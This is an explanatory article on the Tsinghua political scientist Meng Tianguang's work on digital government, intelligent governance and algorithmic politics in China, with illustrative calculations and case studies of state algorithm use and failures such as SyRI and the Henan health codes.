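# Meng Tianguang on intelligent governance and technology-enabled state capacity in China

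## Meng's work on digital government before 2023

Meng Tianguang (孟天广) is a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence change what the Chinese state can do. Meng received a doctorate from Peking University in 2013, having spent a year of the program at Harvard, then moved to Tsinghua as a postdoctoral fellow and became a tenured professor there in December 2022. Tsinghua University's profile page, *Meng Tianguang*, also lists Meng as deputy director of the university's Laboratory of Computational Social Science and National Governance. Meng's main books are *Process-Oriented State Governance* (2022), the edited *Introduction to Intelligent Governance* (2023), two reports with Zhang Xiaojin on digital government in China, and *Introduction to Computational Political Science* (2026). Meng works close to the institutions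 under study. Tsinghua University's older CV, *Dr. Tianguang MENG*, lists Meng as Party secretary of the School of Social Sciences, and since June 2025 Meng has been deputy chair of a national technical committee on the platform economy.

State capacity, the idea behind most of this work, is a state's ability to gather information, make decisions and carry them out across its territory. Michael Mann, a sociologist, gave the classic account in 1984, distinguishing two kinds of power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and put decisions into effect. An emperor could have great despotic power but very little infrastructural power. Chen Mingming (2023), in *数字化治理* (Digital Governance), recalls the historian Ray Huang's diagnosis that the imperial Chinese state could not measure its own finances,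 army or economy precisely, so it fell back on crude and simple rule. In Europe, war pushed states to count, and records of births, deaths and marriages became compulsory from 1597, partly because armies wanted to know how many men they could call up.

State governance (国家治理) is the Chinese term for how party, government and society together run public affairs, and its "modernisation" has been official policy since 2013. The term does not imply that the state has stepped back, as the English word "governance" often does. Chen Peng (2018), in *党的十八大以来的社会治理体制创新* (Innovation in the social governance system since the 18th Party Congress), treats the modernisation policy and the official change of wording from "social management" to "social governance" as parts of one reform.

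Digital government is government that runs its services, internal work and decisions on digital data and platforms. Huang Huang (2020), in *数字政府* (Digital Government), divides some forty years of Chinese policy into phases of government informatisation, e-government and digital government. According to Huang, the last phase differs from e-government because it aims to modernise governance and treats data as something that itself needs governing.

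### Online voices and willing officials

Meng came to digital government through the narrower question of what officials do with the things citizens tell them online. In 2015 Meng and Li Feng analysed exchanges between citizens and governments on a national online inquiry platform. Several articles followed on responsiveness, or how far and how fast officials act on citizens' requests.

In *From Internet to Social Safety Net*, Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019) examined the largest of these data sets, over 900,000 petitions on a major electronic petition platform. A substantial share of the petitions dealt with the problems of poorer people and came from less developed rural and suburban areas, although one might expect the educated urban middle class to dominate such a channel. Jiang and colleagues then compared the volume of petitions with local policy. They found that online participation, which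 can give governments information they lack, led them to put more emphasis on social welfare and to widen the coverage of a low-income assistance programme.

Whether it does so depends on the officials, and officials are hard to survey. A Chinese city leader who gets the question "do you take citizens' suggestions into account?" knows the proper answer. Meng, Pan and Yang (2017), in *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, got round this with a list experiment on 1,377 provincial and city-level leaders. In a list experiment the researchers split respondents at random. One group sees a short list of items and reports only how many of them apply, never which ones. Another group sees the same list with the sensitive item added. Because chance alone decides who sees which list, the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies:

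share = (average count, longer list) − (average count, shorter list)

If the averages were 2.6 and 2.1, for example, about half the leaders would be receptive, but no one could identify which ones. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra item does not change which of the other items they count.

Leaders were generally about equally receptive to suggestions from formal institutions and from the internet. Leaders who saw the relationship between state and citizens as antagonistic were less receptive to suggestions from the internet, but no less receptive to those from formal institutions.

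This result is a problem for efforts to raise state capacity by buying technology. A better platform will collect more suggestions for a city, but it won't change the leader's view of the people making them. The online channel also loses influence when a government is on bad terms with its citizens, which is presumably when it has the most to learn from them. The experiment measures only what leaders report about themselves, and leaders who say they are receptive may still do nothing.

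Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) measured behaviour in a field experiment across 2,103 Chinese counties. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, the working-paper version, reports that about a third of county governments responded to demands that citizens expressed online. Counties were considerably more responsive when the message threatened collective action or a report to higher levels of government, but only the threat of collective action made officials more *publicly* responsive. Counties are at least one level below the leaders in Meng's survey, so the two studies measure different people. Their findings are still compatible, since all the counties could receive messages online but many answered only under pressure.

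### Enablement and empowerment

Meng's more theoretical work on digital government took shape from 2018, as official interest in the subject grew. In its 2017 congress report, the Party had already called for more "intelligent" social governance. Wang Yan and Dong Bei (2018), in *充分运用大数据创新社会治理* (Making full use of big data to innovate social governance), quote Xi Jinping's call for mechanisms that use big data to assist both decisions and social governance. In August 2018 Meng and Zhao Juan published "Big-data-driven intelligent social governance" (大数据驱动的智能化社会治理), in which they tried to develop a theory and a system of governance for this programme. In 2019 they published a study that tracked public attention through searches made from 2011 to 2017 on Baidu, China's main search engine. Unlike petitioners, people using a search engine probably do not intend to address the government.

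The abstract of *大数据驱动与政府治理能力提升* (Big data and the improvement of government capacity) lists the capacities that big data should raise: making decisions, drawing in social groups, integrating them, and 濡化, roughly the ability to instil shared values. State capacity in this literature includes shaping what citizens think as well as learning it, and a platform that gathers information from citizens can also send them the state's messages.

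Meng's 2021 article, "The elements, mechanisms and paths of government digital transformation" (政府数字化转型的要素、机制与路径), sets out the model that the later work builds on. Its thesis, stated in the subtitle, is that 技术赋能 and 技术赋权 form a "two-way drive". English translators tend to render both terms as "technology empowerment", as does Tsinghua's English list of Meng's articles. This translation obscures the difference between them. The first, enablement, means that technology makes government itself more capable (能 is ability). The second, empowerment proper, means that technology makes citizens and social groups more able to speak, organise and take part (权 is power, or right). Meng later added a third mechanism, augmentation, for the machine and collective intelligence that technology brings to public decisions.

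On the government side, the mechanism is mostly organisational. A 2025 introduction in the Chinese *Journal of Public Administration* draws on Meng's 2021 work to describe how digital technology flattens the bureaucratic hierarchy and moves data between departments that used to keep their records to themselves. Tan Haibo and Gao Yingying (2024), in *政府数字化转型* (Digital Government Transformation), divide the task into technology, organisation and institutions. The last two are harder to buy, since a shared database needs departments willing to fill it and rules that require someone to act on what it contains.

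The two mechanisms, empowerment and enablement, depend on each other. When a villager's welfare payment has not come, an online platform lets the villager complain without travelling to the county seat, which is empowerment. The complaint also gives the government data it did not have. If officials can sort complaints by place and subject, notice forty similar ones from the same township and send them all to the right bureau, that is enablement. A visible answer then gives the villager and the neighbours a reason to report the next problem. Without complaints from citizens, the government would process its own records faster but still miss whatever local officials had left out of them. Officials also could not make use of 900,000 petitions without a way to sort and route them.

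The resulting paths start with citizens' demands. Meng and Zhang Bo later titled a book *Citizen Demand-Driven Digital Government Development*, and Beijing's citizen hotline became Meng's main case study.

Meng's own experiment showed a weakness in this feedback loop, which depends on an official who decides whether to take the complaint seriously. "Empowerment" also overstates what a petition platform gives citizens. They gain a voice, but the government owns the platform, chooses the categories and writes the replies. The most effective messages in the county experiment made threats that drew their force from a crowd or a higher office.

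The 2022 article on the "digital governance ecology" (数字治理生态) broadens the two-part model of state and society. It treats government as one of several participants, along with firms, social organisations and citizens, that depend on one another for data and technology. This is more realistic about firms, which build and run much of what a digital government uses but have no obvious place in a model with only "government" and "society". Meng's article with Yan Yu from the same year covers types of data and who owns them, a question that arises once firms are included. An ecology is harder to test than the loop model, which implies that people should stop sending complaints where officials ignore them. It is less clear what observation would count against an ecology. Also in 2022, Meng, Zhao Jinxu and Zhao Juan took a more concrete approach to digital government by assessing 31 provincial-level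 units and 101 large and medium-sized cities.

### What technology cannot repair

The most probing criticism of enablement came from Shanghai, before Meng's 2021 article appeared. In *技术治理的限度及其转型* (The Limit and Transition of Technology Governance), Peng Bo (2020) accepts that technology helps government and asks which tasks it helps with. He sorts public tasks in two ways, adapting a scheme by Francis Fukuyama. First, he borrows from medicine to separate treatment of problems everyone can see from prevention of problems that have not yet appeared. Second, he separates tasks by scale, or how many decisions they require. For each type, Peng judges whether technology helps (+) or mostly fails (−) in four kinds of work.

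| Type of task, with Peng's examples | Collecting information | Calculation | Automated handling | Fine-grained management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale treatment (exchange rates, industrial policy) | + | + | + | + |
| Large-scale treatment (traffic order, firework bans) | + | + | − | − |
| Small-scale prevention (universities, development strategy) | + | − | − | − |
| Large-scale prevention (disease control, community safety) | − | − | − | − |

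Bureaucracies were already good at the tasks in the top row and bad at those in the bottom row. On Peng's account, technology therefore makes the strong parts of government stronger and leaves the weak parts about where they were. The pluses and minuses are his judgements, not measurements, and he applies the categories somewhat inconsistently. His text cites waste sorting as a treatment task with a clear goal, but his table lists it under large-scale prevention.

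Peng's explanation is more convincing than his table. He argues that bureaucracies suffer from vague goals, which departments interpret to suit their own interests, rather than from a shortage of information that technology could fill. Departments will also adapt any new system to serve those interests. When nobody agrees on what good work looks like, superiors cannot judge their subordinates' work, so they ask for more indicators. Peng describes grassroots offices keeping fifty or sixty separate ledgers alongside dozens of electronic systems, and a scheme that became unworkable after it divided community services into several thousand data fields. However well higher levels can monitor those below, they usually issue general instructions and leave their subordinates to find solutions, which often involve very little technology. Shen Feiwei (2021) similarly concludes that technological governance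 in China has remained focused on technical means and neglected the institutions that should support it.

Meng's two-way model partly addresses this. Peng's own remedies include giving lower levels some control over the technology, publishing records that nobody can delete of how each department handles a problem, and letting the public judge the results. These are all close to empowerment. Citizens' complaints also give superiors information that local officials have not filtered, which partly makes up for their inability to see what subordinates do.

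It helps much less with Peng's bottom row. People complain about existing problems, such as a broken lift or a missing payment, rather than an epidemic that has not started. A government that uses complaints to set its priorities will therefore get better at large-scale treatment but may neglect prevention, even as its satisfaction scores rise. Hearing from citizens also does not clarify vague goals or stop departments from guarding their data. Later software can process free text without thousands of fields, which weakens one of Peng's examples, but departments still have the same interests.

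Yu Jianxing and Zhou Xingyu (2023) raise a different objection in *超越技术赋能* (Beyond Technology Empowerment). They identify three schools in Chinese research on digital governance. One studies enablement, another studies change in bureaucratic organisation, and the third studies the whole system of public governance. They argue that each is reasonable but that their separation has limited what the field can explain. Yu and Zhou put the three in chronological order. Enablement is the starting point, organisational change is the trigger, and a rebuilt system is the result on the government's side, so a theory that stops at enablement describes only the first step.

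Meng goes further than this, since the flatter hierarchy and shared data he described in 2021 are changes in organisation, and the ecology he described in 2022 is a view of the whole system. But unlike Yu and Zhou's three-stage sequence, his two-way model doesn't explain when one stage leads to the next, and many governments have bought platforms while keeping their old departments. Meng suggests that demand from citizens could push governments to the next stage, a factor that stays in the background in Yu and Zhou's sequence because they focus on the government's side. That demand still has to act through the hierarchy. Citizens can show a city government that a district is failing them, but the city decides which complaints to count and what happens to the district head.

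## Intelligent governance: the concept set out in 2023

In April 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT's release, Tsinghua's Department of Political Science listed a new article by Meng, "Intelligent governance: a governance proposition for the age of general-purpose AI" (智能治理：通用人工智能时代的治理命题). Intelligent governance is Meng's name for governance in which AI takes part in sensing, deciding and serving. The textbook Meng edited, *Introduction to Intelligent Governance* (智能治理导论), came out the same year.

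The word "intelligent" was already in use before 2023. Tsinghua University's CV for Meng includes a national project on an "intelligent social governance system" that ran from 2018 to 2023. The new element was general-purpose AI (通用人工智能). The Chinese term can also mean "artificial general intelligence", but scholars often apply it to existing systems. Yu Nanping and Huang Hao (2025), in *The Shaping and Impact of Next Generation Artificial General Intelligence on National Governance Paradigms*, date the era of general-purpose AI from ChatGPT.

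Earlier government software usually did one job, and complaints had to fit its predefined fields. A large language model can read a complaint in the caller's own words, find the relevant rule and draft a reply, and it can also do unrelated work for another department. Zhao Juan, Chang Duofen and Meng write in *国内外人工智能治理的发展进路* (The development of AI governance in China and abroad) that general-purpose AI is driving change in how people produce, live and govern, and that its risks need governing too. Song (2025), in *Generative AI facilitates smart governance*, notes that China's 2025 Government Work Report outlined the use of generative AI in smart governance.

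A 2026 textbook, *数字公共治理理论基础* (Theoretical Foundations of Digital Public Governance), describes a progression from government websites and social media accounts to big-data platforms, and then to large models and joint human-machine decisions. Digital government covers the earlier stages, in which software stores records, moves them between departments and counts them. Officials interpret those records themselves, whereas in intelligent governance the software does some of the interpreting.

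In *算法政治* (Algorithmic Politics), which restates the mechanisms of the 2023 concept, Meng Tianguang and Wu Peilin (2024) trace the change to learning algorithms. A conventional algorithm follows steps a programmer wrote, while a learning algorithm derives its rule from data and can revise it as more data arrive. The department using a learning algorithm may therefore be unable to say what the rule is. The boundary with digital government is blurry, since a hotline could use a learning algorithm to sort calls long before ChatGPT.

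"Intelligent governance" can have more than one meaning in Chinese. In *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance*, Lyu distinguishes the current model, governing society by means of intelligence, from the future one, governing an intelligent society. Meng's concept is mainly about government's own use of AI.

### One complaint, three mechanisms

Meng and Wu cite the 2023 article for three ways algorithms become part of governance: they enable government, empower society and augment decisions. The third is an addition to the two-way model of 2021. Meng Qingguo, Guo Yuanyuan and Wu Jinpeng (2023), also at Tsinghua, use the same three Chinese terms in *数字社会治理的概念内涵、重点领域和创新方向* (Digital social governance) and recommend all three as ways to improve people's lives.

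An invented example shows how the three fit together. A resident of an old apartment block calls the city hotline one November evening because the radiators are cold.

Enablement begins when software turns the call into text, recognises a heating problem, finds the company that supplies the block and sends it the case with a deadline. Meng and Wu's real examples are automated checks on welfare applications, automatic recognition of traffic violations and systems that assist judges with sentencing. They expect enablement to speed up paperwork and also to let government observe the economy and society, and intervene in them, across more areas, for longer and in finer detail. In the heating example, one winter of calls gives the city a map of cold flats without a survey.

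Empowerment concerns what the resident making the call is able to do. A chatbot explains the minimum temperature in the city's heating rules and helps the resident word the complaint. The resident can follow the case online and see that neighbours have complained too. Meng and Wu describe empowerment as a gain in people's ability to process information, voice demands and act together. But the government runs both of their examples, which are chatbots and software that analyses what people write online so that officials can respond. The software can even analyse text by people who never meant to address an official.

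Chatbots can also make things worse. At a roundtable in Beijing in September 2023, which Ren Mengshan and colleagues (2024) published as *数字善治与数字方法* (Good digital governance and digital methods), the media scholar Huang Chuxin said that when staff go off duty and leave a robot to answer the public, people get the same template reply whatever they ask, and the government loses credibility. Large models write more varied replies than the robots Huang had in mind, but a fluent reply doesn't fix the heating in someone's flat.

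By January the invented city has three hundred heating complaints, and augmentation can begin. A model combines the complaints with the age of the pipes and the weather forecast to estimate which blocks will lose heat in the next cold spell. Engineers correct the estimates where they know a crew has already replaced a pipe. The housing bureau then decides which pipes to replace first, which may not help the original caller. This partly answers Peng Bo's objection that technology helps least with prevention, because old complaints can warn of new failures. The method works only for things that fail often and in similar ways, as pipes do.

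Meng and Wu separate the mechanisms in theory but accept that they often intertwine in practice. The overlap is large enough to make the mechanisms hard to measure. For instance, Meng and Wu count automatic recognition of traffic violations as enablement, but a system that also issues the fine has made a decision, so it falls under augmentation as well.

### Eight ways to build an algorithm into a decision

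To explain augmentation, Meng and Wu borrow a scheme that the legal scholar Karen Yeung published in 2018. It breaks regulation into three steps. Somebody sets a standard, somebody finds out how the world compares with it, and somebody acts on the result. An algorithm can do each step in one of two ways:

- **Standard.** The standard is fixed, or the system adapts it as it learns.
- **Data.** The system reacts to past data, or it predicts something that nobody has observed yet.
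- **Action.** The system acts automatically, or it advises a person who decides.

The three choices are independent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types. The examples in the table are illustrations, not cases from Yeung or Meng.

| Standard | Data | Action | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Past | Automatic | A camera system fines a car for breaking the speed limit |
| Fixed | Past | Advisory | Software flags a pension claim that lacks a document, and a clerk checks it |
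| Fixed | Predicted | Automatic | A barrier closes an underpass when forecast flooding exceeds a set depth |
| Fixed | Predicted | Advisory | Inspectors receive a list of buildings whose predicted fire risk exceeds a set score |
| Adaptive | Past | Automatic | Traffic lights reset their own timing from the last ten minutes of traffic |
| Adaptive | Past | Advisory | A hotline system learns what is normal for each district and alerts staff to unusual numbers of calls |
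| Adaptive | Predicted | Automatic | A road toll rises and falls with forecast congestion |
| Adaptive | Predicted | Advisory | A model learns from each repair which heating pipes are likely to fail and suggests where to send engineers |

The speeding fine and the pipe forecast differ on all three choices. With the speeding fine, the limit is 60 km/h for everyone, the camera records something that has already happened, and no official looks at the case before the fine goes out. People exercise judgement earlier, when they set the limit, and later, if the driver appeals. The appeal has a definite question to settle, which is whether the car was travelling above 60 km/h at that moment.

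No such question exists for the pipe forecast. Suppose the model gives a pipe a 30% chance of failing this winter and the engineers replace it. Nobody will know whether it would have failed. The bureau can check the model only by looking at many pipes it did not replace and seeing whether about 30 in every 100 with that score fail. If it replaces every pipe with a high score, it can't check whether those scores were accurate.

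Whether a system advises or acts automatically also depends on office procedures. If engineers can accept the model's suggestion with one click but must write a report each time they overrule it, they will accept most suggestions. The system is then nearly automatic in practice, even if it is officially advisory.

Yeung's scheme covers only part of what Meng means by augmentation. Meng and Wu define augmentation as using algorithms to pool many people's wisdom and so improve decisions. Yeung's eight types all divide work between a machine and an official, and none includes the residents or outside experts whose knowledge the algorithm is supposed to pool.

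### Information as the link to state capacity

Meng uses information to explain why the three mechanisms should make a state more capable. At the September 2023 roundtable, Meng argued that a government has to understand a complex society before it can decide well or respond to it, and that digital technology helps it understand. Meng and Zheng Siyao published "An information theory of state governance" (国家治理的信息理论) in 2023, and Meng's 2025 sequel with Liu Yuzhi examines how information enters the state (信息何以进入国家).

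Meng distinguished the exchange of information within the state, between higher and lower levels and between departments, from the exchange between state and society. The state collects information from society to understand it, and society uses the information the state releases to understand and supervise the state. According to Meng, the two exchanges used to run separately, but digital technology has joined them, so a government's ability to process information internally now affects its dealings with the public. In the heating example, the resident gets a useful answer only if the hotline has access to the heating company's records.

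This produces what Meng calls "digitalised state capacity" (数字化国家能力), which includes the ability to understand how society works and to guide and regulate public opinion. Meng added that digital tools let the state bypass intermediate organisations and intervene directly with individuals or households. A rise in this capacity does not by itself mean that citizens are better off.

Scholars outside Meng's group also tie information to state capacity. Tang Shiping, Gao Ling and colleagues (2022), in *国家能力* (State Capacity), divide state capacity into coercion, extraction, service delivery, and a fourth dimension combining information gathering and leadership. Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information capacity and social order*, cite recent work that treats legibility, or how well a state can "read" its society, as a fundamental component of capacity, and point out that the politics of collecting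 and using information remain poorly understood.

Such definitions make part of Meng's claim true automatically. If gathering information is one component of state capacity, a platform that gathers more of it raises capacity even if no official reads the messages. The more interesting claim is that better information leads to better decisions and execution. But the studies of city leaders and county governments from the 2010s suggest that officials can have the information and still not act on it.

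Information can also be distorted as it passes up to higher levels of government. Fahey, Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Law of Information States*, argue that government could not function without producing information, and that the division of informational powers between levels of government works as a form of regulation. If the district in the heating example marks its own cases as solved, the city learns only what the district chooses to report, however good the software is. The city can get an account the district doesn't control by phoning the resident to ask whether the radiators are warm. This improvement comes from a rule about who checks the case, and the only technology it needs is a telephone.

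Meng told the roundtable that the state cannot produce the digital technology it needs for governing and so has to buy it, which makes the state both the regulator of technology firms and their customer. Meng, Song Wenjia and Zhang Jingxian later used the information framework to study this relationship in an article that Tsinghua's politics department announced in March 2025. Also at the roundtable, the communication scholar Hong Yu warned against romanticizing new technology, which may deliver far less than people imagined once it is used within existing power relations.

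### The human-sensing city

Meng and Yan Yu applied similar thinking to cities in "The human-sensing city: a Chinese model of smart city governance" (人感城市：智慧城市治理的中国模式), which the department listed in June 2023. As the name suggests, a human-sensing city detects problems through its people, whereas smart-city projects usually rely on cameras, meters and other devices.

Zhang Hongmou takes a more data-centred view in *城市智能治理中的感知、反馈与闭环* (Sensing, Feedback, and Closed-Loops in Urban Intelligent Governance). Zhang thinks many cities have built up data and platforms but neglected algorithms and applications. Zhang proposes treating real-time city data as the sensor, using them to model the effects of a policy, and feeding the results into the next round of policy, with much of the loop automated. The paper gives examples from Amsterdam, Nairobi and Sanya.

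Residents can act as sensors, but they report less often than devices do and can describe a wider range of problems. A thermometer in every flat would record only the temperature, day and night. A resident reports once, after getting cold enough to bother, but may also mention that the heating company's repair crew came, asked for cash and left, which no device had been installed to detect.

The main difficulty is what to make of silence. Zhang explains the feedback loop in Bayesian terms, meaning that the city starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives, and the same approach works for complaints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of blocks have a faulty pipe. In a talkative district, a faulty block produces a complaint in a given week 60% of the time, and a sound block 5% of the time. After a complaint, the probability of a fault is

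(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%.

In a quiet district, where people are ten times less likely to call whether or not there is a fault, the figures are 6% and 0.5%. A complaint there still raises the estimated chance of a fault to 57%. But a week without complaints lowers the estimate from 10% to about 4.5% in the talkative district, and only to about 9.5% in the quiet one. A city that takes a lack of complaints as satisfaction in both districts will send its engineers to the talkative one and leave the quiet one with about twice the rate of undetected faults. More calls from the talkative district will not correct the mistake. The city has to find out separately how willing people in each district are to complain, for instance by inspecting some blocks that nobody has called about.

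## Algorithms, institutions and the limits of capacity: the 2024 account

The 2023 concept describes what AI could do for a government. In *Algorithmic Politics*, Meng and Wu ask why states want algorithms, where they get them, and who gains or loses power afterwards. Algorithmic politics (算法政治) is the study of these questions. It covers governance by algorithms, which means using algorithms to govern, and governance of algorithms, which means regulating them. Most of the article is about governance by algorithms.

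The article describes three stages in a government's uptake of an algorithm. In adoption, the government decides that it wants one. In embedding, the algorithm becomes part of the government's daily work through enablement, empowerment and augmentation. In coupling, the algorithm and the existing institutions settle into a lasting arrangement. The last two labels fit loosely, because Meng and Wu define embedding as obtaining the technology and coupling as using it, but discuss uses under embedding and ways of obtaining algorithms under coupling. Since a city normally has to find a supplier before its staff can use the product, the sequence is easier to follow as adoption, acquisition and use.

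### Why governments adopt algorithms

Meng and Wu collect four explanations from the literature, and each gives a different reason why a city might, for example, buy software to check benefit claims.

The functional explanation is that the software does the job better. It is fast, saves staff costs in the long run, and treats similar cases the same way. It can also tailor services to individuals and find patterns in the data that officials would miss.

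The second explanation is that software suits the way bureaucracies work. The sociologist Max Weber described an ideal bureaucracy as impersonal, specialised and bound by rules, which also describes a computer program fairly well. For a benefits office that already works from written criteria, software is a natural extension of its work. Weber worried that such organisations would become an "iron cage", and some Chinese scholars now write of an "algorithmic cage".

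Third, the city's leaders may believe in social engineering. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) criticised governments that tried to redesign whole societies on scientific lines. Believers in such projects can reply that earlier ones failed because the technology was too weak, and that big data has fixed this. The writer Evgeny Morozov calls this attitude "solutionism".

Finally, a company may have persuaded the city to adopt the technology. Chinese authors use the terms "algorithmic shadow bureaucrats" and "algorithm capture" to describe firms pressing their products on government and gaining influence over public decisions in return.

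All four explanations can apply to the same purchase, but they predict different patterns of adoption. If function matters most, the offices with the longest backlogs should buy first. If fit matters most, the offices with the clearest rules should buy first, whatever their backlog. If business influence matters most, purchases should follow the vendors' sales networks. Meng and Wu do not test these predictions, and they describe their article as mainly normative, with single cases as evidence.

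The answer matters for state capacity because only the functional explanation gives a reason to expect adoption to raise it. A city may buy a system because its mayor admired a neighbouring city's control room. That system may still work well, but the purchase is not evidence that it does, so the number of platforms is a poor measure of capacity.

### Buying, building and sharing

A government can get an algorithm from a firm, build one in-house, or develop one with universities, non-governmental organisations or volunteers. The table lists the strengths and weaknesses that Meng and Wu attribute to each route.

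| Route | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from a firm, or set up a joint venture | Professional skill and usually better performance | The firm knows more than its customer, so supervision is hard, and capture and rent-seeking become possible |
| Build in-house | Officials and engineers work side by side, keep adjusting the system, and retain the expertise | Many governments lack the staff and the money |
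| Build with society, for example through an open competition | Draws on outside ideas and softens the choice between making and buying | Narrow applications, doubtful reliability, and weak results on large or complex tasks |

Building a system in-house also makes it harder to game, because the engineers can respond quickly and the details stay inside government, but it is usually too expensive. An agency that buys its system often takes little part in the design, and when the system makes a mistake, the agency cannot explain why. Mei Lirun (2022), in *人工智能时代国家治理的算法依赖及其衍生难题* (Algorithm dependence and its derivative problems of state governance), concludes that the state's dependence on algorithms is in a sense dependence on AI firms. Poorer local governments presumably have the least choice in how they obtain a system, so the weakest administrations may also end up with the systems they understand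 least.

### Officials, departments and experts

Software that takes over officials' decisions reduces their discretion, or freedom to judge individual cases, and leaves them to monitor the system and handle exceptions. According to Meng and Wu, software that only advises officials increases their discretion, because they also decide how to use its advice.

That may be too optimistic, since an official who follows the machine's advice can also blame it when things go wrong. Papagianneas (2023), in *Smart Governance in China's Political-Legal System*, cites research by Stern and colleagues, who argue that Chinese courts have been so keen on AI because it gives court leaders an attractive source of information and control, and gives frontline judges a lighter workload and a way to pass on responsibility for decisions. Judges who want to avoid that responsibility would have little use for extra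 discretion.

Power also moves between organisations. Data scientists and technology firms gain influence over public decisions without holding public office. The department that runs the algorithm gains more say than departments that only use it or supply it with data.

Meng and Wu expect algorithms to change the old imbalance of information between levels of government and so shift power between them, but they don't say in which direction. As in the heating example, a district keeps its advantage over the city when it reports on its own work, and loses some of that advantage when data reach the city directly.

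Institutions also shape the technology. The best evidence in the article is a comparison by Meijer and colleagues of German and Dutch predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will occur. Both police forces reorganised their work around the software. The German force developed an "algorithmic cage", with tighter control from above, while the Dutch force developed an "algorithmic colleague", which relied more on cooperation between equals. Meijer and colleagues attribute the difference to organisational norms and administrative culture. Two cases cannot rule out other causes, but they suggest that a county that copies Hangzhou's software may not get the same results.

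### What a more capable state can do to its citizens

Meng and Wu name three kinds of danger, beginning with unequal power. People with money and connections can more easily manipulate an algorithm. If a formula allocates public housing, for example, an applicant with money can pay an adviser to explain which answers raise the score. The state, working with a new "coding elite", gains the power to rate and rank people. Ordinary people have little say in this, and anyone who refuses to be digitised may lose access to public services.

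Algorithms damage due process partly because an automatic decision can be made instantly, leaving no stage at which the person affected could object. Predictive systems can direct public resources without consultation, debate or expert review. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the contractor or say that nobody can explain the algorithm. Mei likewise finds that everyone involved can use a black-box algorithm as an excuse.

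The last danger is that the state will govern according to a simplified picture of society. Meng and Wu break the work of an algorithm into five steps: define a problem, put it in formal terms, collect data, turn the data into knowledge, and intervene. The second step can leave out a lot. If "families in hardship" becomes "households below a certain income", a family that earns slightly more but spends half its income on dialysis will get nothing, even if every later step works perfectly.

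A government can also intervene in new ways, by acting on a prediction before anything has happened or by building its rules into a system's design to steer people without giving an order. If an online form has no box for disputing a debt, some people will pay without disputing it. Meng and Wu call this a softer kind of control, but it can be harder to resist than a command, because people can see a command and complain about it.

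### Failures abroad, and what they leave untested

The failures the article documents all occurred outside China. From 2014 to 2020 the Dutch government used SyRI, a system that scored people's risk of committing welfare fraud, and refused to disclose how it worked. Civil-society organisations sued, and a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI because it violated human rights standards.

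The second Dutch case was much worse. In 2013 the tax administration's benefits department introduced a risk model for childcare benefits. In 2019 it emerged that the system had unfairly classed tens of thousands of parents as potential fraudsters. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Even a fairly accurate fraud model can flag a lot of innocent people. Suppose 500,000 families in an invented country claim a benefit and 1% of them cheat. A model that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest families will flag 4,500 cheats and 24,750 honest families, so about 85% of the flagged families have done nothing wrong. With the same model, the harm to these families depends on the procedure that follows a flag. A request for receipts is a nuisance, but a demand to repay years of benefits can ruin them.

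About 60 police departments in the United States used PredPol, a crime-prediction system that was supposed to transform policing. Nobody could properly evaluate whether it worked, which Meng and Wu attribute to the complexity of the algorithm. A simpler obstacle, related to the self-reinforcing bias they mention elsewhere, is that police patrols affect the data. For example, a northern and a southern neighbourhood might each have 100 offences a month, of which police record 40 if they patrol there and 20 if they don't. If the first patrols happen to go north, the records will show twice as much crime there, the software will send patrols north again, and the next month's records will appear to confirm its prediction.

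Meng and Wu also cite a 2022 report by the Data Justice Lab, a research group, which identified 61 automated decision projects that authorities in the United States, Australia, Canada and other countries had cancelled or suspended. The reasons included doubts about effectiveness, public criticism and lawsuits. Many of the projects dealt with welfare fraud, policing or child protection. We can't calculate a failure rate from this figure without knowing how many projects continued.

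It is also unclear what these cases show about China. A project is cancelled only when somebody notices that it is failing and can stop it. SyRI ended because organisations could sue the government and a judge could rule against it. A researcher who looks for cancelled systems will find more of them in countries with independent courts and an aggressive press, even if the software is equally bad everywhere. The lack of Chinese cases in the article might therefore mean that Chinese systems make fewer mistakes, that officials fix the mistakes quietly, or that the victims have nowhere to complain.

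In one well-known Chinese case from 2022, some depositors of rural banks in Henan province, who could not withdraw their savings, found that the health codes on their phones had turned red. People in China needed a green code to move around freely during the pandemic. Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) analysed 9,328 posts about the case on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究*, a study of how the public perceives algorithmic risk in automated administrative discretion. They found that the reaction was sudden and mostly negative, that opinion leaders drove much of the anger, and that attention was most concentrated in richer regions.

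The Henan case doesn't match the foreign ones very well, because officials had the codes turned red and a badly trained model was not the cause. The depositors needed a rule against using a health system for other purposes and somebody able to enforce it. Publishing the source code would not have helped them. Public anger can draw attention to an abuse, but we can learn little from posts on Weibo about the mistakes that never become news.

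*算法行政* (Algorithmic Administration), a 2024 review by Liu Te, Zheng Yueping and Cao Mengbing, calls for more research on how algorithmic administration works in China's institutional setting. One useful study would take a random sample of automated decisions in a Chinese city, have experienced officials decide the same cases without seeing the system's decisions, and then check how many of the people the system had wronged got their decisions corrected. Unlike a list of scandals, this would measure separately how often the system makes errors and how often they are corrected.

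### Regulating the algorithms

Meng and Wu admit that their article leaves out how the state should regulate algorithms. Meng had already written about this with Li Zhenzhen in "Governing algorithms" (治理算法, 2022). According to Hongxia Wu (2024), in *Research on Ethical Risks of Algorithms in the Big Data Environment*, the 2022 article discusses values in terms of power and rights, and solutions in terms of technology and community. Its main concerns are controllability, transparency, security and fairness.

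These concerns cover the Dutch cases well enough, since SyRI lacked transparency and the childcare system lacked fairness. But the concerns can conflict, and listing them does not settle which should take priority. For example, publishing the exact formula of a fraud model makes the model easier to challenge but also easier to cheat. One compromise is to tell each person the reasons for their own score and disclose the full formula only to a court or auditor, but this requires a court or auditor that the agency can't overrule.

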